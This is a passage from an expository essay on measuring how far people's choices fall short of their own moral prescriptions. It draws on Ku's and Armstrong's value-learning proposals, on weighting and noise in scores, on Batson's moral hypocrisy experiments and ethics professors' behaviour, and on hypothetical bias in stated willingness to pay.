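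The program begins by working out what each brain believes and wants. It looks for a *decision algorithm*, a description of the brain in terms of beliefs, preferences and choices, that matches the brain's physical workings. Letting the brain's physical state develop and then translating the result into a decision must always give the same decision as translating the state first and then running the algorithm.

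Many algorithms might pass, and Ku lists further criteria for choosing among them in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. The best algorithm compresses the brain's workings into a short description and explains as much of them as possible. It also interprets the person charitably, as someone whose beliefs obey the laws of probability and who acts sensibly to achieve her goals.

Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, a charitable interpreter rejects the reversed planner, under which Mara always chooses what she wants least, because it makes her as irrational as anyone could be. But charity alone doesn't rule out the possibility that Mara simply wants to do whatever she does, because that would make her perfectly rational. To rule this out, Ku has to rely on the algorithm matching what goes on inside the brain, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer never saw.

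The algorithm can contain *higher-order* utility functions, which rank ways of valuing and deciding and prescribe changes to Mara's ordinary values. They play much the same role as her evaluation function, except that the program finds them in her brain and she may never have put them into words. Ku leaves open what these functions are in people, but suspects they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, in which a person has adjusted her principles and her judgements about cases until they agree.

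We might expect the program to apply these prescriptions directly. Ku thinks the brain is too messy for that, so the program instead simulates every way the person might develop, which she calls the person's possible continuations. It then combines their utility functions, giving more weight to continuations that

- better satisfy the person's own higher-order standards,
- are freer from unrelated distortions of value (Ku calls this *agential identity*), and
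- are more likely.

Here is how this might work for Mara, with invented scores. For simplicity, we multiply the three scores and average the weights on giving, whereas Ku combines whole rankings.

| How Mara might develop | Weight on giving | Meets her standards | Free from distortion | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks it over and comes to care more | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.162 |
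| She carries on much as she is | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.126 |
| A stroke leaves her indifferent to others | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

The average is 0.15. Using likelihood alone would have given 0.10, mainly because carrying on much as she is would have counted for 70% of the total instead of 43%. With 0.15 as the target, Mara has made 30% of the change she should make, up from 20% when we accepted what she said.

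The program translates each person's concepts into the things in the world they refer to, and finally combines the results for different people. Ku compares the outcome to a centre of gravity.

Several readers asked what counts as a distortion. One pointed out that what looks like a bias in one person may be a taste in another, and that people's distortions are a large part of what makes them individuals. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. She expects such changes to include the effects of noise, bias and mere association, but she doesn't define distortion by these causes. She doesn't think all agents share the same norms, and even people who do can still differ if the norm takes their current state into account. Another reader worried that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they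 are playing, and that many people would like to freeze those views. Ku answered that her method discounts such influences unless the person's own standards endorse them.

Her definition is clear, but applying it depends on finding the right standards. If Mara adopts a preacher's views after one rousing sermon, we might call that a distortion, but it is a change she endorses if one of Mara's standards is to trust her church on moral questions.

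Others doubted that anyone could run the program. One reader asked how many scientific breakthroughs we would need to map a brain to the values of its rational self. Ku replied that, as far as she knew, Kolmogorov complexity is the only quantity in the program that is impossible to compute, and that an approximation could replace it. She granted that the rest might take absurdly long to compute. She had written automated tests for about 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones, because code meant for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. Another reader thought the program might still serve as a model of the ideal.

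Another objection was that beliefs and desires depend on who is interpreting. A being that could predict every particle in Mara's brain would have no need to mention what she wants. So when Ku chooses the algorithm that best explains a brain, we can ask who it is the best explanation for. The critic suggested that the machine should interpret people by the standards they use for one another. Ku holds that a physical state really is a desire if it plays the right role in the brain, so desires exist whether or not a particular observer needs them. But the critic's suggestion seems hard to avoid in practice, since somebody has to decide how much weight to give charity relative to compression.

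Ku accepted one technical objection. Her method of combining rankings only ordered outcomes, so it couldn't determine whether a middling outcome is better than an even chance of the best or the worst. She planned to rank lotteries instead, as von Neumann and Morgenstern had.

### Moving toward the people one values

Ku describes how people would change if they followed their own standards. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models how they might actually change. In the model, a person weighs her own welfare against other people's, and her *moral theory* consists of the weights she puts on six principles: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (as between friends) and indirect reciprocity (toward members of a wider cooperative community). The value she places on someone is the sum of her weights on the principles that apply to that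 person, plus any special attachment she feels. She infers other people's weights from what they do, much as an observer infers Mara's.

She then adjusts her own weights to satisfy two *meta-values*, which are preferences about what values to have. One is *external alignment*, which moves her weights toward those of the people she values, in proportion to how much she values them. Suppose Mara values her sister at 0.8 and a colleague at 0.4, and nobody else. Her sister puts a weight of 0.05 on all people and the colleague puts 0.35. Mara's best weight is then

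(0.8 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.35) / 1.2 = 0.15.

The other is *internal alignment*, which reduces the mismatch between how much her principles tell her to value each person and how much she really does. Suppose she values each of five foreigners at 0.1, her weight on all people, and then falls in love with one of them, whom she now values at 0.6. If we consider only these five, the weight that minimises the squared mismatches is the average of 0.6 and four 0.1s, which is 0.2, so her weight on all people doubles.

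In the simulations, 20 people with narrow loyalties passed their values on to the next generation. When 25% of each generation formed a new attachment to someone chosen at random, impartial principles outweighed narrow ones after three generations. When people formed attachments mainly to those they often met, the same change took about ten generations. With only 5% forming attachments, little changed in either case, and attachments had almost no effect without internal alignment. Once a society was impartial, attachments within the in-group didn't make it narrow again, because impartial principles already covered those people. But hatred could, as hating someone narrowed a learner's principles in separate simulations of one learner.

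Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that people can remove a mismatch without widening their concern. A father with homophobic views who learns that his son is gay might change his principles, but he might instead treat his son as an exception or come to love him less. The researchers didn't fit their model to data on real people, and they say this version is unlikely to be fully correct.

In the model, external alignment is one possible source of background trends. If the people Mara admires give 20, it pulls her toward giving 20 whether or not she prescribes it. To separate this pull from the influence of her prescription, the observer needs an issue on which she prescribes something different from what those people do. The model can't represent a gap between what she prescribes and what she does, because it uses the same weights for her judgments and her actions.

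### Do people change when they mean to?

Health psychologists have run experiments on one step between prescribing a change and making it, the step from intending to acting. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pools 47 experiments in which a randomly chosen group received a treatment that strengthened their intentions. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) gives more results from that analysis, and results from two later analyses by Rhodes and Dickau (2012) and McDermott and colleagues (2016). The effects in the table are differences between the treated and comparison groups, in standard deviations.

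| Experiments | Number | Effect on intentions | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran, intentions changed | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Webb and Sheeran, no significant change in intentions | 15 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Rhodes and Dickau, physical activity | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues, physical activity or healthy eating | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

In the first row, behaviour changed about half as much as intentions, but the change in intentions probably didn't cause all of the change in behaviour. Treatments that barely affected intentions still changed behaviour by 0.20, presumably by other routes, such as making people more confident. Compared with those treatments, those that did change intentions added 0.59 to intentions and only 0.16 to behaviour, about a quarter as much. This comparison is rough because the experiments differed in other ways. The reviewers also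 selected experiments with significant effects on intentions, which favours lucky results and probably makes the 0.66 too high.

Intentions predict behaviour better when they are stable. Conner and Norman cite a 2007 study in which intentions and behaviour correlated at 0.60 among people with stable intentions, but at 0.27 among those whose intentions shifted. Intentions also predict behaviour better in people who feel a strong moral obligation, which is encouraging for prescriptions. A related analysis of attempts to change attitudes found larger effects when people were trying to do more of something than when trying to do less. The father may therefore find it easier to add an hour of volunteering than to cut two hours of work.

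These experiments can't show what happens when someone prescribes a change but forms no intention to make it, and Mara may be in that position.

Research on personality comes closer to testing whether people acquire the motives they would like to have. According to Hudson et al. (2018), about 85 to 95% of people say on standard questionnaires that they want to change their traits. Most of these desires are wishes rather than prescriptions, since someone can want to be more outgoing without thinking that anyone ought to be.

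In *Volitional personality trait change*, Hudson and Fraley (2015) followed people for 16 weeks in each of two experiments. Those who wanted more of a trait, such as extraversion or conscientiousness, tended to report increases in it and in related daily behaviour. Of the two training programmes they tested, one helped people change by teaching them to make specific "if this happens, then I will do that" plans, and the other had no effect.

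The Psychologist, a publication of the British Psychological Society, noted that the participants had rated themselves, and that ratings from their friends would have been a useful check. It also raised the possibility that something else, such as peer pressure, might have caused both the wish to change and the change itself.

The result has held up in similar studies, but the effects are small. *Change Goals Robustly Predict Trait Growth* (2020) combined 12 studies with 2,238 people. Over 16 weeks, people with strong change goals gained about 0.16 standard deviations more in extraversion and emotional stability than people with average goals, and about 0.05 more in agreeableness and openness. A gain of 0.16 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

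*A Systematic Review of Volitional Personality Change Research* (Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn, 2024) compares such gains with a background trend. It estimates that traits normally change by about 0.04 standard deviations in three months, and by 0.14 in people with strong goals but no training. In the same studies, people with average goals also grew by about 0.06, so the remaining 0.08 is associated with having a strong goal. With training, the average change was 0.22, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.005 to 0.43. The 0.22 is the difference between scores before and after training, so it includes the background trend and any regression to the mean.

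Over longer periods, the effect of wanting to change may disappear. Lücke and colleagues measured the traits of 382 German adults four times over two years. People's goals didn't consistently predict how their traits changed, even when they considered the goals important and achievable. Several year-long studies, also without training, found no match between goals and changes, and in some, people who wanted more of a trait ended up with less.

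Lücke and colleagues suggest that wanting to change does little unless people put themselves in situations where they act differently. Hudson et al. tested a similar idea by distinguishing between planning to behave differently and doing so. Personality changed only in people who carried out their plans. But Hudson et al. did not randomly assign people to carry out their plans, so those who did may already have been changing.

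## How should the differences be weighted and combined into one score?

The father's progress of 0.29 gives an hour at work the same weight as an hour of volunteering, but he may not think they matter equally. Any method that combines several differences into one number has to weight each of them, even if the weights are all equal.

The simplest method uses the formula

score = 1 − (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

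Each g is the gap between what a person does and what they prescribe in one kind of situation, and each w is the weight the observer gives that kind of situation. The gaps run from 0 (full agreement) to 1 (the largest possible disagreement). The observer can measure them as a Kendall distance, the share of a budget wasted, or the share of choices that went against the prescription, as long as the measure is the same throughout.

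The choice of scale gives some gaps more influence than others, even when the weights stay the same. Mara gives 15 less than she prescribes. The most she could have missed her standard by is 80, by giving everything away, so we could divide her gap by 80 to get 0.19. If only giving too little counts as a miss, the most she could have missed by is 20, and her gap becomes 15/20, or 0.75. Her gap in giving then counts four times as much in the total.

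### What each kind of weight assumes

Weighting each difference by how often the choice arises measures how far a person's choices in an ordinary month depart from what they prescribe. This assumes that every choice matters equally, so returning a borrowed pen counts as much as reporting a colleague's fraud.

Weighting by *stakes* avoids that, but the observer then has to decide what was at stake and for whom. For example, a lie that makes a friend lose her job may have no consequences for the liar.

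Weighting each difference by how strongly the person holds the prescription might seem fairer, but it assumes that we can compare strengths across topics. It also assumes that people don't become less committed to a principle because they keep breaking it. If their commitment does weaken this way, the largest differences lose weight.

*Feasibility* weights reduce a gap's effect on the score when complying was difficult. If Mara lost her job in June, few people would blame her for falling short that month. But her rule that anyone in her position should give 20 may already exempt people without an income, in which case there is no gap in June to discount. The observer also has to distinguish what she couldn't do from what she would have disliked doing.

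Finally, *reliability* weights reduce the influence of gaps that the observer measured badly. They make the total more precise but don't reflect moral importance. People answer hard moral questions less consistently than easy ones, so these weights shift the score toward the easy questions.

Which of two people scores better can depend on how much weight grave choices get. For example, Person A may nearly always follow their own prescriptions in everyday choices but rarely in grave ones, while Person B follows theirs less often in everyday choices but much more often in grave ones.

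| | Everyday gap | Grave gap | Total, weighted by frequency (0.9, 0.1) | Total, weighted by stakes (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

A has the smaller total if everyday choices get more than 0.7 of the weight, and B does if they get less. I think the observer should report this threshold so that readers can see how much weight they would have to give everyday choices to prefer either person's record. If one person had the smaller gap in both kinds of choice, that person would have the smaller total whatever the weights.

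The stakes weights are also ambiguous. If 0.2 and 0.8 describe what is at stake in a single choice, the observer should multiply each by how often that choice comes up, because small stakes add up. The products are 0.18 and 0.08, which become 0.69 and 0.31 when rescaled to sum to 1. The two people then almost tie, at 0.35 for A and 0.34 for B.

A weighted mean lets good conduct in one area make up for bad conduct in another. If A has gaps of 0.9 and 0.1 in two equally weighted areas, A's score is 0.5, the same as for someone with a gap of 0.5 in both. An observer who thinks one gap of 0.9 is worse than two of 0.5 can square the gaps before averaging them, then take the square root of the average. This raises A's score to 0.64 and leaves the other person's at 0.5.

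Weights affect measures of change too. The father prescribed a change of (3, −2, 1) and made a change of (1, 0, 1). If we give the second entry, his working hours, a weight of 4, the squared length of the prescribed change becomes 9 + 4 × 4 + 1 = 26. The products still add up to 4, because his working hours didn't change. His cosine falls from 0.76 to 4/√(26 × 2) = 0.55, and his progress falls from 0.29 to 4/26 = 0.15. Recording work in half-hours and everything else in hours has the same effect. If we give the weight of 4 to volunteering instead, his progress rises to 0.41.

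### How much of the gap is noise?

Suppose someone picks a particular option 80% of the time, at random. Two records of her choices will disagree whenever she picks the option on one occasion and not on the other, which happens with probability

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

This is her *noise floor*. If one record contains her choices and the other her prescriptions, and both favour the same option 80% of the time, they will also disagree 32% of the time. A raw gap of that size between two such records is therefore no evidence that she fails to do what she prescribes.

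To correct for noise, the observer needs to know how often the person's choices differ from each other when the same decision is repeated, and how often her prescriptions do. These two rates are the noise floors. Suppose the person chooses an option with probability p and prescribes it with probability q. Subtracting the average of the noise floors from the raw disagreement, which is how often a choice differs from a prescription, gives exactly (p − q)². If she keeps her money 80% of the time but says one ought to only 20% of the time, the raw disagreement is 0.68, each floor is 0.32, and the remainder is 0.36, or 0.6 squared.

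The only way to estimate the floor is to ask the same question again. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 404 people who took part in three to five sessions. In each session, they saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients and chose who in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them.

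On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. If everyone were equally changeable, two records of the same person would disagree on 11 to 32% of answers, and this floor would be somewhat lower if a few people made most of the changes. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study with up to ten sessions, found rates of 10 to 18% for controversial cases. Both studies asked who *should* get the kidney, so they show that prescriptions are noisy as well as choices.

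These rates may be too low. In six coin tosses, the side that comes up more often accounts for about 66% of the tosses on average, so someone who chose by tossing a coin would look 34% changeable instead of 50%. Also, 1,410 people entered the study by Keswani and colleagues, and those who dropped out or failed the attention checks were probably less careful than the 404 who remained.

Some of the variation was systematic. People changed their answers more when the comparison was close by their own standards and when they took many features of the patients into account. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that the models differed slightly more the further apart the sessions were. Some people came to rely on fewer features. They may have been getting tired, in which case the observer should trust their early answers, or working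 out what they really thought, in which case the observer should trust the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone, and need to ask people for their reasons.

Even with the noise floor subtracted, a score needs a confidence interval. If a person's choices and prescriptions disagree on 20 of 50 questions, the gap is 0.40, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.54, which includes the floor of 0.32. If they disagree on 160 of 400 questions, the gap is still 0.40, but the interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.45 and excludes that floor. The floor is also an estimate, so the observer should allow for uncertainty in both the gap and the floor.

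The weights affect the width of the interval. Suppose we observed A make 90 everyday choices and 10 grave ones, and each gap is the share of choices that went against A's prescriptions. Weighted by frequency, A's total is 0.18, plus or minus 0.06. Weighted by stakes, it is 0.74, plus or minus roughly 0.15, because it depends almost entirely on the ten grave choices. Many people would find weighting by stakes most sensible, but it gives the least certain scores because grave choices are rare.

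Repeating a question reduces random error but not an error that is the same every time. If Mara exaggerates to look generous, she can say 20 in all ten sessions.

### Armstrong's synthesis of preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants, has tried to work out how to combine a person's conflicting preferences into one utility function for an AI system to follow. He described the project in the Future of Life Institute's 2019 interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*.

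He starts from *partial preferences*, which are judgements people make in their heads about a small part of the world. Someone might prefer seeing a film with a friend to seeing it alone, with no view about how this compares with anything else. Because of his theorem about behaviour, he looks for these preferences in people's thoughts. It is hard to read them off a brain, or to ask questions that reveal them without creating them.

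The next step is to put the partial preferences on a common scale. Armstrong currently assigns 1 to the best possible outcome and 0 to the average one. He then weights each preference by how strongly the person feels it, and adds them up. Here is how that could work for Mara, with invented numbers for her comfort and for the good her gift does.

| Gift | Comfort | Good done | Comfort, rescaled | Good done, rescaled | Sum with equal weights |
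|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0 | 9 | −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

Giving 20 comes out best. If she could also give all 100, that would be terrible for her comfort (−26) and do no more good than giving 50 (9). Including this option lowers the average for comfort so much that the difference in comfort between giving 5 and giving 50 becomes small after rescaling. The sums for 5, 20 and 50 become −1, 0.83 and 1.17, so adding an option that nobody would take changes the method's recommendation from 20 to 50. Armstrong says in the interview that he looked for a rescaling method with all the formal properties one would want and didn't find one, although several seem acceptable to him.

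Conflicts that remain are settled using *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what preferences to have or how to combine them. They mostly change weights. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins and also has preferences about a conveyor belt. The robot has a meta-preference that only the bins should matter, which reduces the weights on its conveyor belt preferences to zero.

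The robot doesn't give a preference the same weight every time someone asks, so each weight has a mean and a standard deviation. In another of its meta-preferences, the robot has chosen to adjust for reliability by subtracting the standard deviation from the mean. A preference with a mean weight of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 then counts for 6, and a steadier one with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 0.5 counts for 6.5.

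The model also gives some positions on the belt a positive value, a result that its description calls odd. Common sense suggests that none should be positive. This happens because the robot has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg elsewhere, so the procedure gives both categories the same average.

In *Moral as a preference label*, Armstrong doesn't build in extra weight for moral preferences. He agrees that human rights should outrank a taste in music, but he would use each person's meta-preferences to determine by how much. He treats rationality similarly in *Toy model #6*, as one of several ways to settle conflicts. People don't always change their minds when they can't find the flaw in an argument, and he thinks we wouldn't always want them to.

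By default, he adds up preferences about the world. For preferences about oneself, such as wanting to believe only what is true, he uses something closer to the minimum, so that a gain on one can't easily make up for a large loss on another.

Armstrong expects people to reject any account of their preferences that a machine gives them, partly because it came from a machine. He acknowledges other difficulties too. People want to keep improving morally, and he can't fully explain how to allow this without letting their values drift at random. Many preferences are also undefined in unfamiliar situations. He distrusts repeated idealisation, so he keeps the result close to a person's present preferences. In his cautionary tale, a man who keeps wanting to be more compassionate ends up valuing rocks as much as people. Ku, by contrast, gives extra weight to futures that satisfy a person's higher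 standards. Armstrong put the chance that his approach would succeed at about 10%, and the chance that some of its ideas would help other approaches at 95%.

The project is useful for measuring gaps mainly as a study of weights. Its synthesis would combine Mara's wish to keep her money and her belief that she ought to give into a single function, leaving no gap to measure.

Armstrong's tolerance for rough weights doesn't carry over to ranking people either, because a small change in the weights can matter more there. He argues that an AI system that gives one moral theory 45% of the weight and another 55% might build a very different future from one that weights them equally, but that if one future is acceptable, the other should be too. In the ranking, A and B swap places when the weight on everyday choices moves from 0.69 to 0.71.

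### Who sets the weights?

Mara seems the obvious person to set the weights, since the score is meant to hold her to her own standards, but the observer shouldn't infer them from her choices. Anything she neglects would get little weight, so her neglect would shrink the gap when it should widen it. *Relative exchange rate between preferences* recommends copying how people actually trade one preference off against another, which makes sense for a machine that serves someone but would defeat the purpose of this score.

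If the observer asks Person A for the weights instead, she can favour the areas where she does well. The same behaviour earns her 0.82 with frequency weights and 0.26 with stakes weights. The observer can reduce this bias by asking for the weights before A sees any results, and by asking what weights should apply to anyone in A's position, including B.

Anyone else who sets the weights has interests too. A bank would care most about debts, and a church about donations. The people who suffer from A's grave choices have some claim to a say in how much those choices matter, though they may disagree with each other.

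*An Assessment of Weighting Methodologies for Composite Indicators* (2012) compared weightings for an index of economic well-being. The original weights did best among the explicit ones but were controversial, and equal weights seemed the least objectionable. Equal weights look neutral, but the totals they produce depend on how the observer divides the list into categories. With one everyday category and one grave one, A's total is 0.5 and B's is 0.3. If the observer splits the everyday category into food, travel, money and manners, each with the same gap as the original category, A's total falls to 0.26 and B's rises to 0.36.

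### A profile instead of a number

Because of these problems, the observer should usually report a profile, which lists each gap with its interval and noise floor. A's profile would show a small gap in 90 everyday choices and a very large one in 10 grave ones. A reader who cares only about grave choices could find that gap in the profile but couldn't recover it from a score of 0.82.

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of how people think about allocating kidneys, questions whether we can assume stable preferences and well-defined utility functions in moral matters at all. This is a further reason for caution about combining the differences into one score. A profile of separate scores can show that someone has settled views about promises but none about kidneys, which an average would hide.

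Sometimes people need a single number, for example to follow one person over several years. In that case, the observer should choose the weights before seeing the data, keep them the same, and report how much the score changes under other reasonable weights.

### When people know they are being scored

There are easier ways to improve a score than behaving better. People can lower the standards they prescribe, and someone who prescribes nothing can't fall short. If the score gives less weight to weakly held prescriptions, people can also improve it by sounding unsure, and if it excuses what wasn't feasible, they can commit their money elsewhere first. Armstrong notes that what people say about their preferences is unreliable when they have strong incentives not to tell the truth, and a score that affects someone's job or reputation would create such incentives.

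People can also focus their effort where it improves their score the most. Under frequency weights, each of A's 9 everyday slips and 9 grave failures adds 0.01 to the total, so avoiding an everyday slip improves the score as much as avoiding a grave failure and is probably much easier.

The observer can prevent some of this manipulation by recording people's prescriptions before telling them about the score, then measuring their later conduct against those prescriptions. Hiding the weights would make the score harder to manipulate, but people could not then challenge a judgement about whether they live up to their own principles. If only the person being scored sees the result, they have much less reason to manipulate it, though they may still want to think well of themselves.

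## How far do people's choices lie from what they prescribe?

Mara gives a quarter of what she says anyone in her position ought to give. Researchers have looked for gaps like hers in laboratories, surveys, payments and phone records. They usually find one, but its size depends heavily on what they count as the prescription and the choice, and on how they compare the two.

### Flipping a coin and ignoring it

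The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues designed an experiment in which people could privately give themselves the better of two tasks, though they thought they ought to leave the assignment to chance. Each participant assigned one task to herself and the other to a stranger, who would believe that the assignment was random. One task earned tickets for a $30 raffle, while the other was dull and earned nothing. Afterwards, the participant described the morally right way to assign the tasks and rated the morality of her own method from 1 to 9.

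*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) reports three versions of an experiment in which 80 female undergraduates each assigned one of two tasks to herself and the other to another person. In the simplest version, 16 of 20 took the better task, although only one said that this was moral. In another, the instructions said that most participants thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance, and offered a coin to flip. Ten of 20 flipped it, and nine of those ten took the better task. If all ten had followed a fair coin, the chance of at least nine getting the better task would have been about 1%.

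In this design, people prescribe by saying which procedure is right, and they choose by assigning the tasks once. The distance is how many more people took the better task than expected by chance. About five of the ten people who flipped the coin should have lost, but only one gave the better task away, so roughly four ignored the result.

Participants who flipped a coin to assign the tasks might have told themselves that heads meant whatever suited them. To rule this out, Batson's group labelled the two sides of the coin in *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), but this made little difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice and Empirical Moral Psychology*, 28 of 40 people flipped the labelled coin, and 24 of those 28 took the better task. A fair coin would have given about 14 of them the worse task, so about 10 of those 14 overrode the result. Only two of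 the 40 said that taking the better task was the most moral thing to do.

These are estimates for a group, since nobody saw which flippers had lost. In 2002, Batson's group secretly watched 32 people flip. Sixteen either lost or manipulated the flip, for example by flipping again until they won. They rated the morality of what they had done at 5.56, compared with 7.45 for people who won honestly and 3.89 for people who took the better task without flipping. Using these ratings as the prescription would give a smaller gap than using people's answers about the right procedure. *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (2025) uses a later version of the experiment that shows each person's departure more simply. A computer assigns maths problems to everyone who asks for a random draw, so anyone who then reports taking the other task must have overridden the result.

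People can narrow the gap by changing either their choices or their standards. When participants sat facing a mirror, half of those who flipped the coin took the better task, as chance would predict, compared with 85% when the mirror faced the wall. Batson suggests that seeing themselves made people compare their behavior with their standards. But in another of the 1999 experiments, when nothing had brought moral standards to mind before people acted, self-awareness moved their standards toward their behavior and made them act less morally.

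Imagining the other person's position, much as Hare recommended, also had a large effect. By default, participants in a 2003 experiment received two raffle tickets for each correct answer and the other person received none, but they could switch to one ticket each. Of those first told to imagine themselves in the other person's place, 83% switched, compared with 38% of those who weren't.

Batson's participants named the right procedure after they had acted, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit what they had done. In the coin versions, they had also just read what most people considered fair, and some may have been repeating it. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* reports the same pattern in three experiments with 256 people, using a game about dividing money. In one experiment, people's choices contradicted their own statements, and in another, people accepted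 a coin flip only if they could fudge the result.

One well-known finding about moral hypocrisy is that people judge a transgression more leniently when a member of their own group commits it. Robertson et al. (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, tried to reproduce this in two experiments, with 610 and 606 people. FORRT's replication archive lists the attempt as failed in its entry *Moral Hypocrisy*. The attempt tested whether people judge different offenders by different standards, so it is not evidence against the coin experiments, but those were small and would benefit from replication on a similar scale.

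People's choices in a laboratory may also be a poor guide to their choices elsewhere. In a *dictator game*, one person divides money with a stranger who has no say. Researchers usually assume that an equal split is the fair one, so the prescription is theirs and not necessarily the participant's. A 2011 analysis that pooled many such games found that people gave away about 28% on average. But in a 2013 study described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an actor at a Las Vegas bus stop gave people $20 in casino chips, saying he had no time to cash them. He told them they could split the chips with a man standing nearby, but all of them kept the full amount.

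People's choices also depend on which options they have. The economist John List gave two people $5 each, then gave one of them another $5 to share or keep. Of those who could only give, 71% gave something. When participants could also take up to $5 from the other person, only 10% gave anything, and the average participant took $2.48. Adding the option to take presumably changed few people's views about fairness.

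### What ethics professors say and do

Schwitzgebel and Rust studied this question outside the laboratory in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), published in 2014 as *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*. They surveyed 573 American professors, of whom 198 specialised in ethics, 208 in other areas of philosophy and 167 worked in other departments. The professors first rated acts from "very morally bad" to "very morally good", then answered questions about their own behaviour. For some acts, the researchers also had independent records of what the professors did.

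The table compares professors who took a moral position on an act with those who didn't.

| Moral position | Measure of behaviour | Those who took the position | Those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating the meat of mammals is bad | Said they ate it at their last evening meal | 27% | 47% |
| Failing to answer students' emails is bad | Share of test emails answered | 63% | 61% |
| Voting regularly is good | Votes per year in state records | 1.17 to 1.19 | 1.11 |

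Professors who condemned eating meat were less likely to eat it than those who didn't, but more than a quarter of them still reported eating it at their last evening meal. Ethicists were far more likely to condemn eating meat than professors outside philosophy (60% versus 19%), but almost as likely to report eating it at that meal (37% versus 45%). However, more ethicists ate no meat at all (27% versus 13%).

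The email results show how self-reports can mislead. The researchers sent the professors up to three messages that appeared to come from students. Professors who took the duty to reply more seriously claimed to answer more of their email, but they were no more likely to answer these messages. Of the 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and received all three messages, only 31% answered all three. Some of them said later that they had been thinking of students whose names they knew, and they wouldn't have recognised the invented names. Even so, a study that relied on self-reports would have found a link between attitude and conduct that didn't appear in the direct measure.

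Asking about a specific occasion can reveal some of the errors in people's reports of their habits. Of the professors who said they ate meat at one meal a week, 21% also said they had eaten it the evening before. Even if they ate meat only in the evening, that figure should have been about 14%, or one in seven.

The questions about charity come closest to Mara's case. The professors said what percentage of income a typical professor should give, and later what percentage they themselves had given in 2008.

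| | Should give | Gave | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 5.9% | 3.7% | 0.33 |
| Other philosophers | 4.8% | 2.6% | 0.46 |
| Professors in other departments | 4.8% | 3.6% | 0.62 |

The averages exclude answers of zero and limit the influence of a few very large figures. On average, ethicists gave about 63% of what they prescribed. A professor who matched these averages exactly and had a utility function of Mara's form would fall short of her standard by more than a third, but would waste only about 0.6% of her income by that standard. Depending on the measure, one could fairly call the gap large or trivial.

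The correlations measure whether people who prescribe more also give more, not how far their giving is from what they prescribe. If everyone gave exactly half of what they prescribed, the correlation would be perfect even though everyone fell short. The ethicists' low correlation is therefore compatible with the averages, which show that other philosophers were furthest from their own standards.

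Some people gave more than they said others should. A quarter of the professors outside philosophy answered zero when asked what a typical professor should give, but only 6% said they had given nothing. So at least 19% gave to charity without thinking that a typical professor should. They presumably regarded giving as good but optional. A measure that counts any difference between "should" and "did" would give them a worse score for donating.

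How the question was asked also mattered. The professors' ratings of "donating 10% of one's income to charity" on the scale from bad to good did not correlate with what they gave. Calling an act good commits a person to little. The percentage they said people should give was a prescription, and it did predict their giving.

Across all the acts, Schwitzgebel and Rust found average correlations between attitude and behaviour of 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for everyone else. These differences are well within chance. Ethicists had the strongest link between attitude and behaviour for voting and the weakest for charity. Schwitzgebel and Rust conclude in *The Behavior of Ethicists* that ethicists are neither more nor less likely than other professors to act on their stated views. Later surveys in German-speaking countries and in China also found few differences in conduct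 between ethicists and their colleagues.

### What people say they would pay

Economists have many more direct comparisons between what people say they would pay and what they do pay, because governments often want to know what a clean river or a protected forest is worth to people who will never buy one, and the usual method is to ask them. To check the answers, researchers ask some people what they would pay for something and require real payment from others, or from the same people later. If the hypothetical amount is higher than the real one, the difference is called *hypothetical bias*.

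In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet pooled 29 studies and found that people overstated their valuations in hypothetical questions by a factor of about 3 on average. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies that each used the same method for the hypothetical and real questions, and found a median ratio of hypothetical to real valuations of only 1.35.

Most of the disagreement comes from whether the mean or the median is used. Suppose five studies find ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 8. The median is 1.4, but the ratio of 8 raises the mean to 2.6. Murphy and colleagues' data were skewed in the same way, and their mean was also about 2.6. Ratios are especially prone to such outliers because they become enormous when real payments are close to zero. If people say they would pay 10 and actually pay 1, the ratio is 10. If they say 100 and pay 50, the ratio is 2, although they overstated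 by much more money.

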